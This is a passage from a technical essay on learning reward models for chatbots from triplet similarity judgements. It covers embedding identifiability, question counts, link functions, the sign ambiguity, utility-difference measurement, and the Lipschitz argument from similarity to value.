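The same applies to chatbot replies if each triplet compares replies to a single prompt. Each prompt's replies then have their own embedding, and the answers don't determine how to align the embeddings for different prompts. Pairwise preferences leave only one constant per prompt undetermined, whereas triplets also leave an orientation undetermined.

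### Extra dimensions and curved spaces

Fitting too many dimensions can be as harmful as a gap. Bending a straight line of outcomes into an arc of at most half a circle doesn't change any triplet or quadruple answer, because pairs that are farther apart along the arc are also farther apart in straight-line distance. A researcher who fits a two-dimensional embedding to these answers therefore can't tell whether the outcomes lie on a straight line or a curve, even if they are dense along it.

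With n − 1 dimensions for n outcomes, the geometry adds no information to the triplet answers, because an embedding can produce any order of distances. We can place all the outcomes equally far apart, as at the corners of an equilateral triangle or a tetrahedron, and then move them slightly to get the order we want. Having too few dimensions is easier to notice than having too many, because with too few, usually no embedding reproduces all the answers.

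The space may also be curved, as in methods that place outcomes on a sphere and measure similarity by the angle between them at its centre. Coda and Arias-Castro prove that if outcomes on a sphere of radius 1 in three or more dimensions are dense in an open patch, triplet answers determine their positions up to a rotation or reflection. The fixed radius also sets their scale. The theorem excludes embeddings that put all outcomes at a single point. Such an embedding makes all distances zero, so it never contradicts an answer outright if ties are allowed.

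The requirement is stronger on a circle, where the outcomes must be dense in an open part of the circle that contains a closed half-circle. An exact half-circle is not enough, which Coda and Arias-Castro show by halving every angle. For example, outcomes at 0°, 20°, 60° and 140° give the same triplet answers as outcomes at 0°, 10°, 30° and 70°, although no rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. As with the bent line, the triplet answers don't determine the amount of bending.

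Theorems of this kind assume that people's judgements are Euclidean or spherical, but don't show it. If the answers could not be fitted in a few dimensions, that would be evidence against the assumption, but a good fit in many dimensions is weak evidence for it.

### Outcomes that already have coordinates

So far the outcomes have had no coordinates except those inferred from the answers. Often a researcher can already describe each outcome by measured features and only wants to know how people weigh them. Suppose we describe soups by saltiness and thickness, and the squared distance between soups x and y is

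d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Φ (x − y).

Here x − y is the list of feature differences, and Φ is a matrix that contains a weight for saltiness, a weight for thickness and a number for how the two interact. If saltiness has weight 1, thickness has weight 4 and there is no interaction, a one-unit difference in thickness counts as much as a two-unit difference in saltiness.

Multiplying every entry of Φ by the same positive number changes no triplet answer. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, shows that suitable triplets determine everything else about the matrix. With p features, the matrix has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries. Because its scale doesn't need to be determined, p(p + 1)/2 − 1 comparisons are enough in general, which is 2 for the soups and 54 for ten features. If the matrix uses only r independent combinations of the features and the person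 giving feedback can construct any outcomes they choose, on the order of r(r + 1)/2 + p − r + 1 comparisons are enough, which is 17 for ten features and four combinations.

These counts are low because each comparison in Kumar's analysis is an exact tie. A tie gives an equation that the entries of Φ must satisfy, whereas an ordinary answer gives only an inequality. Kumar's experiment with ten features used 55 comparisons computed from a known matrix, and the recovered matrix predicted as well as the original. People can't choose outcomes that are exactly equally far from an anchor, so they would need to answer more questions to reach a given precision. The number of entries also grows quickly with the number of features. With 4,096 features, a typical size for a language model's internal representation, Φ has about 8.4 million entries.

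If one matrix defines distance across the whole space, a unit of saltiness matters as much in a bland soup as in a salty one. Kumar and Dasgupta drop this assumption and assume only that the distance varies smoothly with the features. They choose a finite set of representative outcomes so that every outcome is close to at least one of them. For each representative, they sort the others by distance from it, and they treat every other outcome as if it were its nearest representative. With N representatives, this takes on the order of N² log N questions.

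Comparisons made with the learned distance are then correct whenever the two true distances differ by more than a chosen tolerance ω. This *additive* guarantee is weak for outcomes that are close together. Two soups with the same nearest representative get a distance of zero, and all comparisons between very similar soups may be wrong. Kumar and Dasgupta therefore also give a *multiplicative* guarantee, under which comparisons are correct whenever one true distance exceeds the other by a factor of more than 1 + ω. To achieve it, they fit a separate feature matrix around each representative, which adds on the order of N p² log(p/ω) questions.

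Both guarantees are about predicting triplet answers, so they don't show that the learned distances are the right size. They also become harder to achieve as features are added. For the additive guarantee, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of representatives by about 2 with two features and by about 1,000 with twenty.

### How precise a finite set can be

A finite set of outcomes keeps some freedom to move, and on a line Ellenberg and Jain prove a bound on how much. Let the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, with one at each end, and let α be half the largest gap between neighbours. For any second embedding that gives the same answers, there is a similarity transformation after which every outcome is within

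2α (log₂(1/α) + 3/2)

of its true position. With 51 evenly spaced outcomes, α is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.16, or 16% of the whole range. With 501 outcomes it is 2.3%. The bound covers the worst case, so a typical embedding may be closer.

The proof works by repeated halving. Triplet answers show which outcomes lie between which others, so we can put the second embedding in the same order as the first and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. In the first embedding, the first outcome to the right of 1/2 is at most 2α beyond it. That outcome is closer to 1 than to 0, so it can't lie to the left of 1/2 in the second embedding, and it can have moved left by at most 2α. The same argument applies to the halves, then to the quarters, and each round adds at most 2α to the possible error. After about log₂(1/α) rounds, the pieces are at most α long. Running the argument from the other end limits movement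 to the right.

The error can't shrink much faster than this. If no outcome lies exactly midway between two others, there are no ties, so every outcome can move slightly without changing any comparison. Ellenberg and Jain use a result from number theory to build such sets with small gaps, and in these sets the distance an outcome can move is almost proportional to α.

Less is known in higher dimensions. Arias-Castro proves that the error for quadruple answers is at most proportional to α, where α is now the greatest distance from any location in the region to its nearest outcome. For triplets, he reports only a bound proportional to the square root of α, under mild conditions on the region. Ellenberg and Jain's result shows that this bound can be improved on a line, but they leave open what the best bound is in two or more dimensions. They do show that moving all n outcomes at random by more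 than about 1/n almost certainly changes at least one answer. Larger movements might still leave every answer unchanged if they are chosen carefully.

The number of outcomes needed to fill the space also grows with its dimension. Halving α takes about twice as many outcomes on a line, four times as many in a plane and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. If people judge chatbot replies on ten independent qualities, no realistic collection of replies is close to dense.

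### How many questions

People don't have to answer every triplet question, because some answers imply others. Jamieson and Nowak showed in 2011 that recovering all the answers exactly for n outcomes takes at least C·n log n questions, where C depends only on the dimension. Arias-Castro describes their proof as a counting argument. For example, a hundred outcomes on a line have 100!/2 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. Each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the order alone takes at least 524 answers.

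*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) proves that on the order of d·n log n answers are enough to predict new answers well, where n is the number of outcomes and d is the dimension. The result applies to randomly chosen questions and people who sometimes make mistakes. For 15 outcomes in a plane, d·n log₂ n is 117, close to the 120 answers that Haghiri and colleagues suggest. For 100 outcomes it is about 1,300, compared with the 66,000 for sorting without a geometry. Constant factors could change these numbers considerably.

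It isn't settled whether fewer comparisons would be enough. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues, 2019) cites Jain and colleagues for the claim that at least this many are necessary, but Jain and colleagues only conjecture it.

An approximate embedding can be built from fewer questions per outcome. Arias-Castro considers a small set of *landmarks* and asks only which of two landmarks is closer to a given outcome. With 10,000 replies and 20 landmarks, there are at most 190 such questions per reply, or about 1.9 million in total, compared with 500 billion possible triplets. The embedding still converges to the right shape if the landmarks become dense in the region, and the number of landmarks can grow arbitrarily slowly relative to the number of replies.

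Finding an embedding that fits the answers is a separate problem, and no known algorithm can solve it in a reasonable time in the worst case. This seems to matter little in practice. Vankadara and colleagues ran about 500 experiments with ten algorithms and found that simple methods, which start from an arbitrary embedding and improve it step by step, usually reached good solutions. But they generated the triplets from points in Euclidean space, so the geometric assumption was guaranteed to hold.

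### What errors add

If people make errors at a known rate, triplet answers can fix an embedding without a dense set of outcomes. Jain and colleagues assume that the link function is known and applies to the difference between two squared distances. Their example is the logistic rule. If D_ij is the squared distance between outcomes i and j, the probability under this rule that a person judges anchor i to be closer to j than to k is

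P(j closer than k) = 1 / (1 + e^(D_ij − D_ik)).

The log-odds of this answer are D_ik − D_ij. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (Ghosh, Chen and Yue, 2019) points out that, once we fix the anchor, this is a Bradley-Terry model in which each other outcome's score is minus its squared distance from the anchor. The answers therefore give all the squared distances from that anchor up to one additive constant.

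Each anchor starts with its own constant, but the constants of different anchors are linked because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. For example, if replies A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the squared distances are 1 between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 9 between A and C.

| Anchor | Answer | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | closer to A than to C | 0.953 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
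| C | closer to B than to A | 0.993 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| A | closer to B than to C | 0.9997 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

These log-odds imply that the squared distances are 1 + c, 4 + c and 9 + c for some number c. Jain and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the differences determine all the squared distances up to a single additive constant.

Knowing the dimension then determines the constant c. On a line, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This holds when c = 0, since 1 + 2 = 3. When c = 1, the distances would be 1.41, 2.24 and 3.16, but the first two add up to 3.65, not 3.16. Only c = 0 puts the three points on a line.

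In general, we can add a positive constant c to every squared distance by giving each outcome a dimension of its own and moving it √(c/2) along that dimension. The resulting n points need n − 1 dimensions, however few the original points needed. So the squared distances in two d-dimensional embeddings can't differ by such a constant if d is less than n − 1. Jain and colleagues prove this differently, for n greater than d + 2, and give a formula for the constant in terms of the differences. Ghosh and colleagues use this formula in an algorithm that first estimates the squared distances from a few landmarks and needs at least d + 3 of them.

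All squared distances are then fixed, and they determine the points up to an isometry. On a line, this leaves only a shift and possibly a reflection undetermined. If the positions were rewards, a reflection would exchange the best and worst replies. These noisy answers also fix the overall scale, which noiseless answers can't, because the link function supplies a unit. If all the distances were twice as large, people would make fewer errors.

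This gain depends on knowing how steep the link is. If the log-odds are β(D_ik − D_ij) with β unknown, the answers determine only β times each squared distance, so the size of the embedding is again undetermined, as the scale of the reward was in the Bradley-Terry model.

As with pairwise preferences, large differences take many answers to measure. In the table, a person with anchor A gives the less likely answer about once in 3,000 answers. Jain and colleagues' bound on the error in the squared distances reflects this difficulty. Under the logistic rule, the bound contains a factor of e^(12γ), where γ is the maximum squared distance allowed between any outcome and the centre of the embedding, so adding 1 to γ multiplies the bound by about 160,000. They prove that the estimated embedding converges to the true one as the number of answers grows, but they don't establish how fast.

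The choice of link also matters, and researchers use several. Suppose anchor C is at 3, with A at distance 3 and D at distance 4. The logistic rule on squared distances implies that people choose A 99.9% of the time. If the log-odds depend on plain distances instead, the figure is 73%. Vankadara and colleagues describe another model, Crowd Kernel Learning, in which the probability of choosing A is (μ + 16)/(2μ + 25), where μ is a constant, 16 is D's squared distance and 25 is the sum of both squared distances. With μ = 0 this is 64%, and doubling all the distances doesn't change it, so the error rate gives no information about the embedding's overall size.

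A wrong link distorts the shape too. Suppose people follow the logistic rule on plain distances, but a researcher fits their answers about A, B and C using the rule on squared distances. The log-odds for the three rows of the table are now 1, 1 and 2. To fit them with points on a line, A and B must be 0.39 apart and B and C 1.07 apart. The second distance is 2.7 times the first, while the true ratio is 2.

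With only three outcomes, the majority answers wouldn't correct this mistake, because both sets of distances produce the same answers, but with a dense set of outcomes they would. If most people answer each question correctly, a researcher can ignore the frequencies and recover the shape, though not the size, from the majority answers without assuming a particular link.

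## If distance means difference in reward

In the four-reply example, the distance between two replies was the absolute difference between their rewards, |r(x) − r(y)|. This is the most favourable assumption for learning a reward from triplets. Asking whether C is closer to A or to D then means asking whether A's or D's reward is closer to C's.

### Everything except which end is good

Rewards lie on a line, so if they densely fill an interval, the embedding theorem applies in one dimension. Noiseless triplets then determine the reward up to r′ = ar + b, where b is any number and a is any nonzero number. A negative a reverses the ranking of replies.

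More triplets can't remove this ambiguity. Changing the sign of every reward leaves every distance unchanged, because |(−r(x)) − (−r(y))| = |r(x) − r(y)|. The answers to all triplet and quadruple questions therefore stay the same, as do their probabilities under any link function that depends only on distances. A policy trained on the reversed rewards would be optimized to produce the worst replies, and the developer couldn't detect the reversal from the triplet data.

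Psychologists who build perceptual scales from triplets have the same problem. Haghiri and colleagues note that if a fitted scale satisfies a triplet, so does its negative. In their simulations, they try both versions and keep the one closer to the true scale, which they know because they chose it. In a laboratory, researchers can use the physical stimulus to choose between the two versions, and one standard method assumes that a stronger stimulus produces a stronger sensation. Chatbot replies have no physical measure of quality that could be used this way.

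A single preference can settle the sign of a instead. If the person prefers D to A, then D is nearer the good end and a must be positive. One preference is enough for all the replies because the triplets already determine their order, except for its direction. The triplets show which of any three replies lies between the other two, and only one order and its reverse fit this information, as in the proof by Ellenberg and Jain. The argument works for a finite set of replies, even if they form groups with a wide gap between them.

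The preference has to be right, because a mistake reverses the whole scale. In the logistic example, the person wrongly prefers A to B about 27% of the time but wrongly prefers A to D only about 0.1% of the time, so asking once is risky for the first pair and much safer for the second. The triplet answers show that A and D are the two ends, so a researcher can pick this pair before knowing which is better. If people compare only replies to the same prompt, each prompt's scale has its own direction and needs its own preference to set it.

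### How far the answers constrain the spacing

With only four replies, the triplet answers leave much more than a and b undetermined. Here are three other sets of rewards, compared with 0, 1, 3, 7.

| Rewards of A, B, C, D | Six pairwise answers | Twelve triplet answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | all the same | all the same |
| 0, −1, −3, −7 | all reversed | all the same |
| 0, 6, 6.5, 7 | all the same | three reversed, one becomes a tie |

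We can see why by looking at three replies at a time. If the anchor is at one end, the answer follows from the order. For example, A is closer to B than to C because B lies between A and C. Only a question whose anchor is in the middle compares two separate gaps. Four replies contain four sets of three, so eight of the twelve answers follow from the order and four compare gaps. Only those four answers change when the rewards become 0, 6, 6.5, 7.

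Two of the four triplet answers imply the other two. They require the gap between A and B to be smaller than the gap between B and C, and the gap between A and C to be smaller than the gap between C and D. Suppose we fix A at 0 and D at 1. The order alone allows any values of B and C between 0 and 1 with B below C. The triplet answers also require C to be below 1/2 and B to be below half of C. If we drew B and C uniformly at random from the values that the order allows, they would meet both conditions one time in eight.

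The triplets therefore rule out most spacings, but those that remain differ a lot. On this scale, C is at 0.43 if the rewards are 0, 1, 3, 7 and at 0.10 if they are 0, 1, 10, 100. Extra replies would narrow the range. With eight replies whose rewards were 0, 1, 2, ..., 7, people who could report ties would say that each reply except the two at the ends is equally far from its neighbours. All the gaps would then have to be equal, and only a and b would remain undetermined.

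If a researcher already knows the person's preferences, the eight answers that follow from the order add nothing about the reward, but they test the assumption that distance means difference in reward. A person who prefers D to C, C to B and B to A, but says that B is closer to D than to C, isn't judging distance that way. Someone answering at random would pass all eight checks about once in 256 attempts. Passing doesn't prove the assumption, because a person who judged only the length of the replies would also pass if the better replies were always longer.

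### The same question as a gamble

Once we know that D is better than A, the question "is C closer to A or to D?" has the same content as a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. C is closer to A when

r(C) − r(A) < r(D) − r(C),

and rearranging this gives

r(C) < [r(A) + r(D)] / 2.

The right-hand side is the expected reward of a gamble that gives A or D with equal chances. If D is worth more than A, a person who maximises expected reward therefore takes the gamble when C is closer to A and keeps C when C is closer to D. In the example, C is worth 3 and the gamble 3.5, so she gambles. If A is worth more than D, the choices reverse. With rewards of 0, −1, −3 and −7, C is still closer to A, but the gamble is worth −3.5, so she keeps C.

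Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, describe the general version, which covers quadruple questions. Suppose a person prefers x to y and z to w, and can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her x on heads and w on tails. The second gives her z on heads and y on tails. She should prefer the second gamble if and only if x and y differ less in utility than z and w do. The triplet question is the case where x and w are both C, y is A and z is D, so the first gamble gives C whichever way the coin lands.

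This scheme requires an event that the person considers equally likely to happen or not. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) develops a theory for measuring both a person's subjective probabilities and her utilities in experiments, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume the probabilities.

The link with gambles mattered because many economists thought that nobody could observe differences in utility. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces the dispute back to Pareto. He remarked in 1909 that a consumer can tell whether she gains more by going from basket of goods A to basket B or from basket C to basket D, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Lange took up the idea in 1934. Allen replied a year later that no act of choice could express such a comparison, so the only evidence for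 it would be introspection or asking people about their experience. A choice between gambles seems to be an act of the kind Allen thought impossible.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Choices between gambles may depend on more than strength of preference. A person might think D is much better than C, and C only slightly better than A, but still keep C rather than gamble on getting D or A, because she dislikes taking chances. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Dyer and Sarin (1982) attribute a person's caution about gambles partly to how much she values the outcomes and partly to how she feels about risk itself.

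For example, suppose a person's strengths of preference for A, B, C and D follow the values 0, 1, 3 and 7, but she chooses between gambles as if each outcome were worth the square root of its value, or 0, 1, 1.73 and 2.65. She keeps C, worth 1.73, rather than take an even gamble between A and D, worth 1.32. But she says that C is closer to A than to D, which predicts that she would take the gamble. Her triplet answers and her gambles disagree on two of the four questions that compare gaps.

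Expected utility theory does not show that a utility function measures strength of preference, as Baccelli and Mongin explain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, she acts as if she maximised the expected value of a utility function, and that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. But the theorem starts from only an order of gambles, and if expected utility represents that order, so does the exponential of expected utility. The utility function is unique only if we decide to represent the order by an expected value, and the order does not imply that equal steps in the function are equal steps in felt preference.

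Defenders of a single scale can reply that the dislike of risk belongs in the description of the outcome. Getting A after turning down a guaranteed C involves disappointment, so it is a worse outcome than simply getting A. Describing outcomes this fully may leave no separate attitude to risk. The reply is coherent, but it makes the equivalence hard to test, because a researcher can explain any mismatch by adding another feeling to the outcome. It also means that A in the gamble is no longer the same outcome as A in the triplet question.

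Which scale a learned reward should use depends partly on what the reward is for. A policy that maximises expected reward makes the choices a person wants under uncertainty only if the reward reproduces her choices between gambles. If triplets measure strength of preference, and that scale differs from the one implied by her choices between gambles, the learned reward will favour some gambles she would turn down. Developers can check whether the scales differ by asking some people for both triplet comparisons and choices between gambles on the same replies.

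### Differences with and without a sign

Suppes and Winet also describe ways to compare differences without gambling. In one, a housewife receives a toaster and a floor waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She presumably makes the trade that gains her more. In another, a man states how much he would pay to replace one commodity with a better one, and how much for a different replacement. The method only requires that he pay more for a larger gain, not that his payments be proportional to the gains.

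These schemes don't depend on attitudes to risk, but they need other assumptions. If the housewife trades the toaster, she ends up with a waffle iron and a waxer, and if she trades the waxer, she ends up with a toaster and a blender. Her choice therefore reveals which pair she prefers. Suppes and Winet point out that her choice measures the separate gains only if the value of one appliance doesn't depend on owning the other. Two chatbot replies to the same prompt would often fail this condition, since the second may repeat most of the first.

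Their theorem doesn't depend on how the comparisons are made. It starts from two relations, one for which of two outcomes a person prefers and one for which of two pairs of outcomes differs more. Eleven axioms govern these relations. Some require each relation to be consistent, and the others include the following.

- The difference between x and y is the same as the difference between y and x.
- Any two outcomes have a midpoint, an outcome that differs equally from both.
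- If y lies between x and z in preference, then x and y differ less than x and z do.
- Differences add up. If y lies between x and z, w lies between u and v, and neither of the two parts of the first interval is larger than the matching part of the second, then the whole first interval is not larger than the second.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another. Enough steps of any size above zero will cover any gap.

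If the axioms hold, there is a function r such that the person prefers outcomes with higher r, and one pair differs more than another when its |r(x) − r(y)| is larger. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The embedding theorem assumes that the outcomes lie on a line, but here that follows from conditions on the person's answers. Researchers can test these conditions, at least in part.

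The theorem rules out reflection only because it includes preferences. The comparisons of differences ignore the order within each pair, so on their own they would allow −r as well as r. The midpoint axiom plays the same role as density in the embedding theorem. If two outcomes differ, they have a midpoint, each half has a midpoint too, and so on without end. No finite set with unequal outcomes satisfies this, and Suppes and Winet concede that six appliances don't, although a larger collection would come closer. They defend the axiom by citing experiments in which people adjust a tone until it seems halfway between two others, but a developer can't adjust a chatbot reply in this way.

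In the trading scheme, however, differences have a sign, because a trade can be a gain or a loss. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 3 and 7 for some person, and we ask whether she would rather move from A to B or from D to C. She chooses A to B, since gaining 1 is better than losing 4. If the rewards were 0, −1, −3 and −7, she would choose D to C. But if we ask which pair is farther apart, she says C and D in both cases. *Foundations of Measurement* (Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, 1971), the standard treatise on the subject, calls the signed kind "algebraic-difference structures" and shows that they determine the scale up to a positive affine transformation. Triplet questions belong to its "absolute-difference structures", which drop the sign and so leave open whether the scale is reversed.

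A developer could therefore get the direction by rewording the question as "Which change would you rather have, from A to C or from C to D?" The developer would already have to know the order to ask which improvement is bigger.

### Whether people can make these judgements

The best evidence that people can compare differences comes from perception. Haghiri and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which eight people looked at pictures of a dotted surface tilted by 0 to 70 degrees, in steps of 10. For every three pictures, the experimenters asked only the question with the middle tilt as its anchor, because they assumed the order was known. This gave 56 different questions, and each person gave 420 or 840 answers. Four methods of fitting a one-dimensional scale predicted new answers about equally well, and the curves of perceived against actual tilt were similar from person to person. For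 two of the eight people, the curve fell in places when fitted with a method that didn't assume it would rise.

Their other experiment used 100 versions of a landscape picture, distorted in three adjustable ways, and three people each answered 6,000 triplet questions. To measure consistency, the researchers asked each of three people 2,000 questions three times. The three answers disagreed on 9.2%, 9.8% and 11% of the questions, so people were mostly consistent. But one dimension wasn't enough to fit their answers, since adding a second clearly reduced the errors for all three people. The best method still mispredicted about 15% of new answers.

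Haghiri and colleagues consider this close to the best achievable because they expect inconsistent answers alone to cause an error of at least 10%, but that figure is probably too high. If a person guesses, her three answers to the same question disagree 75% of the time, but a prediction of any one answer is wrong only 50% of the time. Disagreement on 10% of questions therefore explains an error of at most about 7%, and the rest must come from the fitted embedding or from having too few answers.

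These people judged tilt and distortion, not value. *ResponseRank* comes closer to reward learning because it uses the strength of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Each comparison records which of two replies is better, with some sign of how strong the preference is, and the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest. Ranking "D over A" above "C over B" gives a quadruple answer that also shows which reply in each pair is better. The paper cites Suppes and Winet for the claim that such rankings can identify a reward's spacing as well as its order.

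To fit the rewards, the method treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each step, the chance that a comparison comes next is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward gap. A dummy entry with a gap of zero always comes last, so fitting pushes the preferred reply's reward above the other's in every comparison. If a ranking contains D over A, D over C and C over A, with gaps of 7, 4 and 3, D over A comes first about 94% of the time. A ranking with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The strength signal only has to order comparisons correctly within a group, such as one annotator's answers, so it doesn't matter if some annotators are slower than others.

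The first test used simulated people, with 50 training comparisons in each of 100 trials and simulated response times as the signal. The measure of success was the correlation between the true and predicted absolute reward differences. Under one model of how people choose, the correlation rose from 0.53 for Bradley-Terry to 0.68. Under another, with noisier response times, it rose from 0.50 to 0.56. Like triplets, this measure ignores direction, so a model that reversed every reward would get a perfect 1. The paper therefore presents it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy, which also improved.

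The test with real people used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of replies with four annotations each. Annotators said which reply was better and whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers trained 30 reward models for each signal, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

| Strength signal | Average score |
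|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random strengths | 47.7 |

Agreement among four people is a rough estimate of how often people choose one reply over the other, and the Bradley-Terry model already converts that frequency into a reward gap. The clear gain from using agreement therefore isn't evidence that a person can report the strength of her own preference. Part of the gain may also come from having more labels, since agreement uses all four annotations per pair and the baseline used only one.

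Stated strength is the only signal in the table that comes from asking people for the judgement itself, and its gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The test was coarse because annotators had only two levels of strength, and a third of the comparisons had no partner of different strength, so they added no information about spacing. Response time did no better than random strengths, perhaps because the recorded time included writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

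So people can consistently compare differences between simple pictures, but it is uncertain whether they can do the same for differences in quality between written replies. Neither study asked people which of two replies is closer in quality to a third, which is the judgment this assumption requires.

### Pairs and triplets side by side

If people make errors according to a known link function, triplets also fix the size of the reward gaps, as pairwise preferences do. Suppose the log-odds of a triplet answer equal the difference between the two distances. With A as the anchor, the log-odds of saying that B is closer than C are

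|r(C) − r(A)| − |r(B) − r(A)| = r(C) − r(B),

which is 2 in the example. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same log-odds for preferring C to B. When the anchor is the worst reply, asking which reply is closer to it amounts to asking which is worse. But if the anchor were the best reply, closer would mean better, and the triplet answers can't show which case applies. A known link therefore leaves a shift and a reflection open, even with only three replies.

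If the steepness of the link is unknown, the scale is again undetermined. The standard psychological method for one-dimensional scales therefore sets the two ends to 0 and 1 and estimates the size of the noise along with the positions in between.

If the link is known, triplets determine less about the reward than pairwise preferences do, because they don't show which direction is better. Their advantage is that when the rewards are dense, the majority answers determine the spacing even if the link is unknown, provided that people judge distance by reward.

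The table assumes that the comparisons connect all the replies. The triplet entries in the column for noiseless answers also assume that the rewards densely fill an interval. For a finite set of rewards, the triplets determine the order up to a reversal and put limits on the gaps between them.

| Feedback | What noiseless answers leave open | What answers with a known link leave open |
|---|---|---|
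| Pairwise preferences | any monotone transformation | a shift, r + b |
| Triplet comparisons | a shift, a rescaling and a reflection, ar + b with a ≠ 0 | a shift and a reflection, r + b or −r + b |
| Triplets and one reliable preference | a shift and a rescaling, ar + b with a > 0 | a shift, r + b |

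## If distance means overall similarity

A person asked to judge which of two replies is closer to a third may consider topic, length and tone as well as quality. If triplet answers are based on this overall similarity, they no longer determine the reward up to a shift, a rescaling and a reflection, and on their own they determine nothing about it.

Suppose Ana and Ben eat the same hundred dishes and give identical answers to every triplet comparison. Both say, for example, that a green curry is closer to a red curry than to a lemon tart. But Ana loves spicy food and hates desserts, and Ben has the opposite tastes, so his reward for each dish is minus hers. An algorithm that receives only their triplet answers must learn the same reward for both, and a policy that serves Ana her favourite dish would serve Ben his least favourite.

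This ambiguity is worse than the reflection in the previous section, which a single reliable preference could remove. A third person, Carla, might share all of Ana's and Ben's similarity judgements but like the green curry and the lemon tart far more than everything else. Any ranking of the hundred dishes is compatible with the same answers, because the answers depend on the distances and not on the reward. If we learn that Carla prefers the tart to the red curry, we still don't know how she ranks the other 98 dishes.

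One objection is that taste affects which things a person finds similar. Ana may find two desserts alike partly because she hates them both. Distance then partly measures value, so her answers contain some information about her reward. But Ben may find the same two desserts alike because he loves them both, so his answers could still match hers.

The answers do show which differences between dishes people notice. That helps if people's rewards depend on those differences, but this is an extra assumption.

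### From similarity to value

The usual argument from similarity to reward has three premises.

- Similar outcomes have similar value. More exactly, there is a number L such that |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for any two outcomes x and y. Mathematicians call such a reward Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant.
- The distance learned from triplets matches d, the similarity that the first premise is about.
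- The developer already knows the value of some outcomes, for example because people have rated them.

If k is an outcome with a known reward, it follows that

r(k) − L · d(x, k) ≤ r(x) ≤ r(k) + L · d(x, k).

Each known outcome gives a range that the reward r(x) must lie in. Suppose a customer rates a tomato soup at 2 and a fish soup at 8, and the two soups are a distance of 4 apart. She hasn't rated a lentil soup, which is 1 away from the tomato soup and 3.5 away from the fish soup.

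| L | Range from the tomato soup | Range from the fish soup | Possible rewards for the lentil soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 4.5 to 11.5 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 2.75 to 13.25 | 2.75 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | −3 to 7 | −9.5 to 25.5 | −3 to 7 |

With L = 1.5 we know the lentil soup's reward quite precisely, but with L = 5 we hardly know it. The known ratings also determine which way the reward increases. A customer with opposite tastes would rate the two rated soups at −2 and −8, and with L = 1.5 the same distances would put the lentil soup between −3.5 and −2.75.

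L can't be estimated from triplets, because it is an amount of reward per unit of distance and the answers contain no rewards. If the customer started to care twice as much about every difference between soups, L would double but her triplet answers would stay the same. Noiseless triplets don't fix the unit of distance either, since they determine an embedding only up to a similarity transformation. A known link function could fix that unit, but not the amount of reward per unit.

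Ratings only give a minimum for L. The tomato and fish soups differ by 6 in reward and 4 in distance, so L must be at least 1.5. It could be much larger if the reward changes faster among soups that nobody has rated. The developer therefore has to assume an upper limit.

Kumar and Dasgupta also assume a smoothness constant called L, but theirs limits how quickly judged distance grows as measured features change and has no connection to reward.

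Their method shows why the second premise needs more than correct triplet answers. For a finite set of outcomes, they suggest using ranks as distances, so the outcome nearest an anchor is at distance 1, the next at distance 2, and so on. Ranks reproduce every triplet answer, but if these were the only soups, the fish soup would be twice as far from the lentil soup as the tomato soup is, instead of 3.5 times as far. Their extension to new outcomes also sets the distance between any two outcomes with the same nearest representative to zero, and the Lipschitz bound would then imply that both have exactly the same reward, whatever L is. A developer who knows that the learned distances are wrong by at most e can allow for this by widening each range by L · e at both ends.

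### One "not"

Consider three replies to a patient's question about a medicine that is dangerous with alcohol.

- "Take this medicine with alcohol." (reward −10)
- "Do not take this medicine with alcohol." (reward 10)
- "The museum opens at ten." (reward 0)

Most people would probably say the first reply is closer to the second than to the third, since the first two share a topic and nearly all their words. But the first two differ by 20 in reward, while the first and third differ by only 10. If the first two are 0.1 apart, L must be at least 200, and the same L has to cover all replies. The first premise is still true with an L this large, but it is useless because a reply at distance 1 from the correct instruction could have any reward from −190 to 210.

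We could instead ask people to judge similarity by what would happen if the patient followed each reply. The two instructions would then be far apart, and a smaller L might work. But this moves us back toward the assumption we dropped, that distance measures value.

In *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*, the verb influenced people's judgements of sentence similarity more than the other words did. The verbs described either a friendly exchange or a hostile physical act, so people may have been responding partly to whether the event was good or bad. The study couldn't separate this from a general tendency to focus on verbs, and it doesn't show how much weight people would give to a "not".

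Very different replies can also be equally good. If someone asks what to cook tonight, a curry recipe and a salad recipe might both deserve a reward of 5, so distance can't be treated as difference in reward. This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, which only limits how much the rewards of similar outcomes can differ. But it means we can infer little about the salad's reward from the curry's, so the developer needs known rewards near every kind of reply.

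### Whether similarity judgements behave like distances

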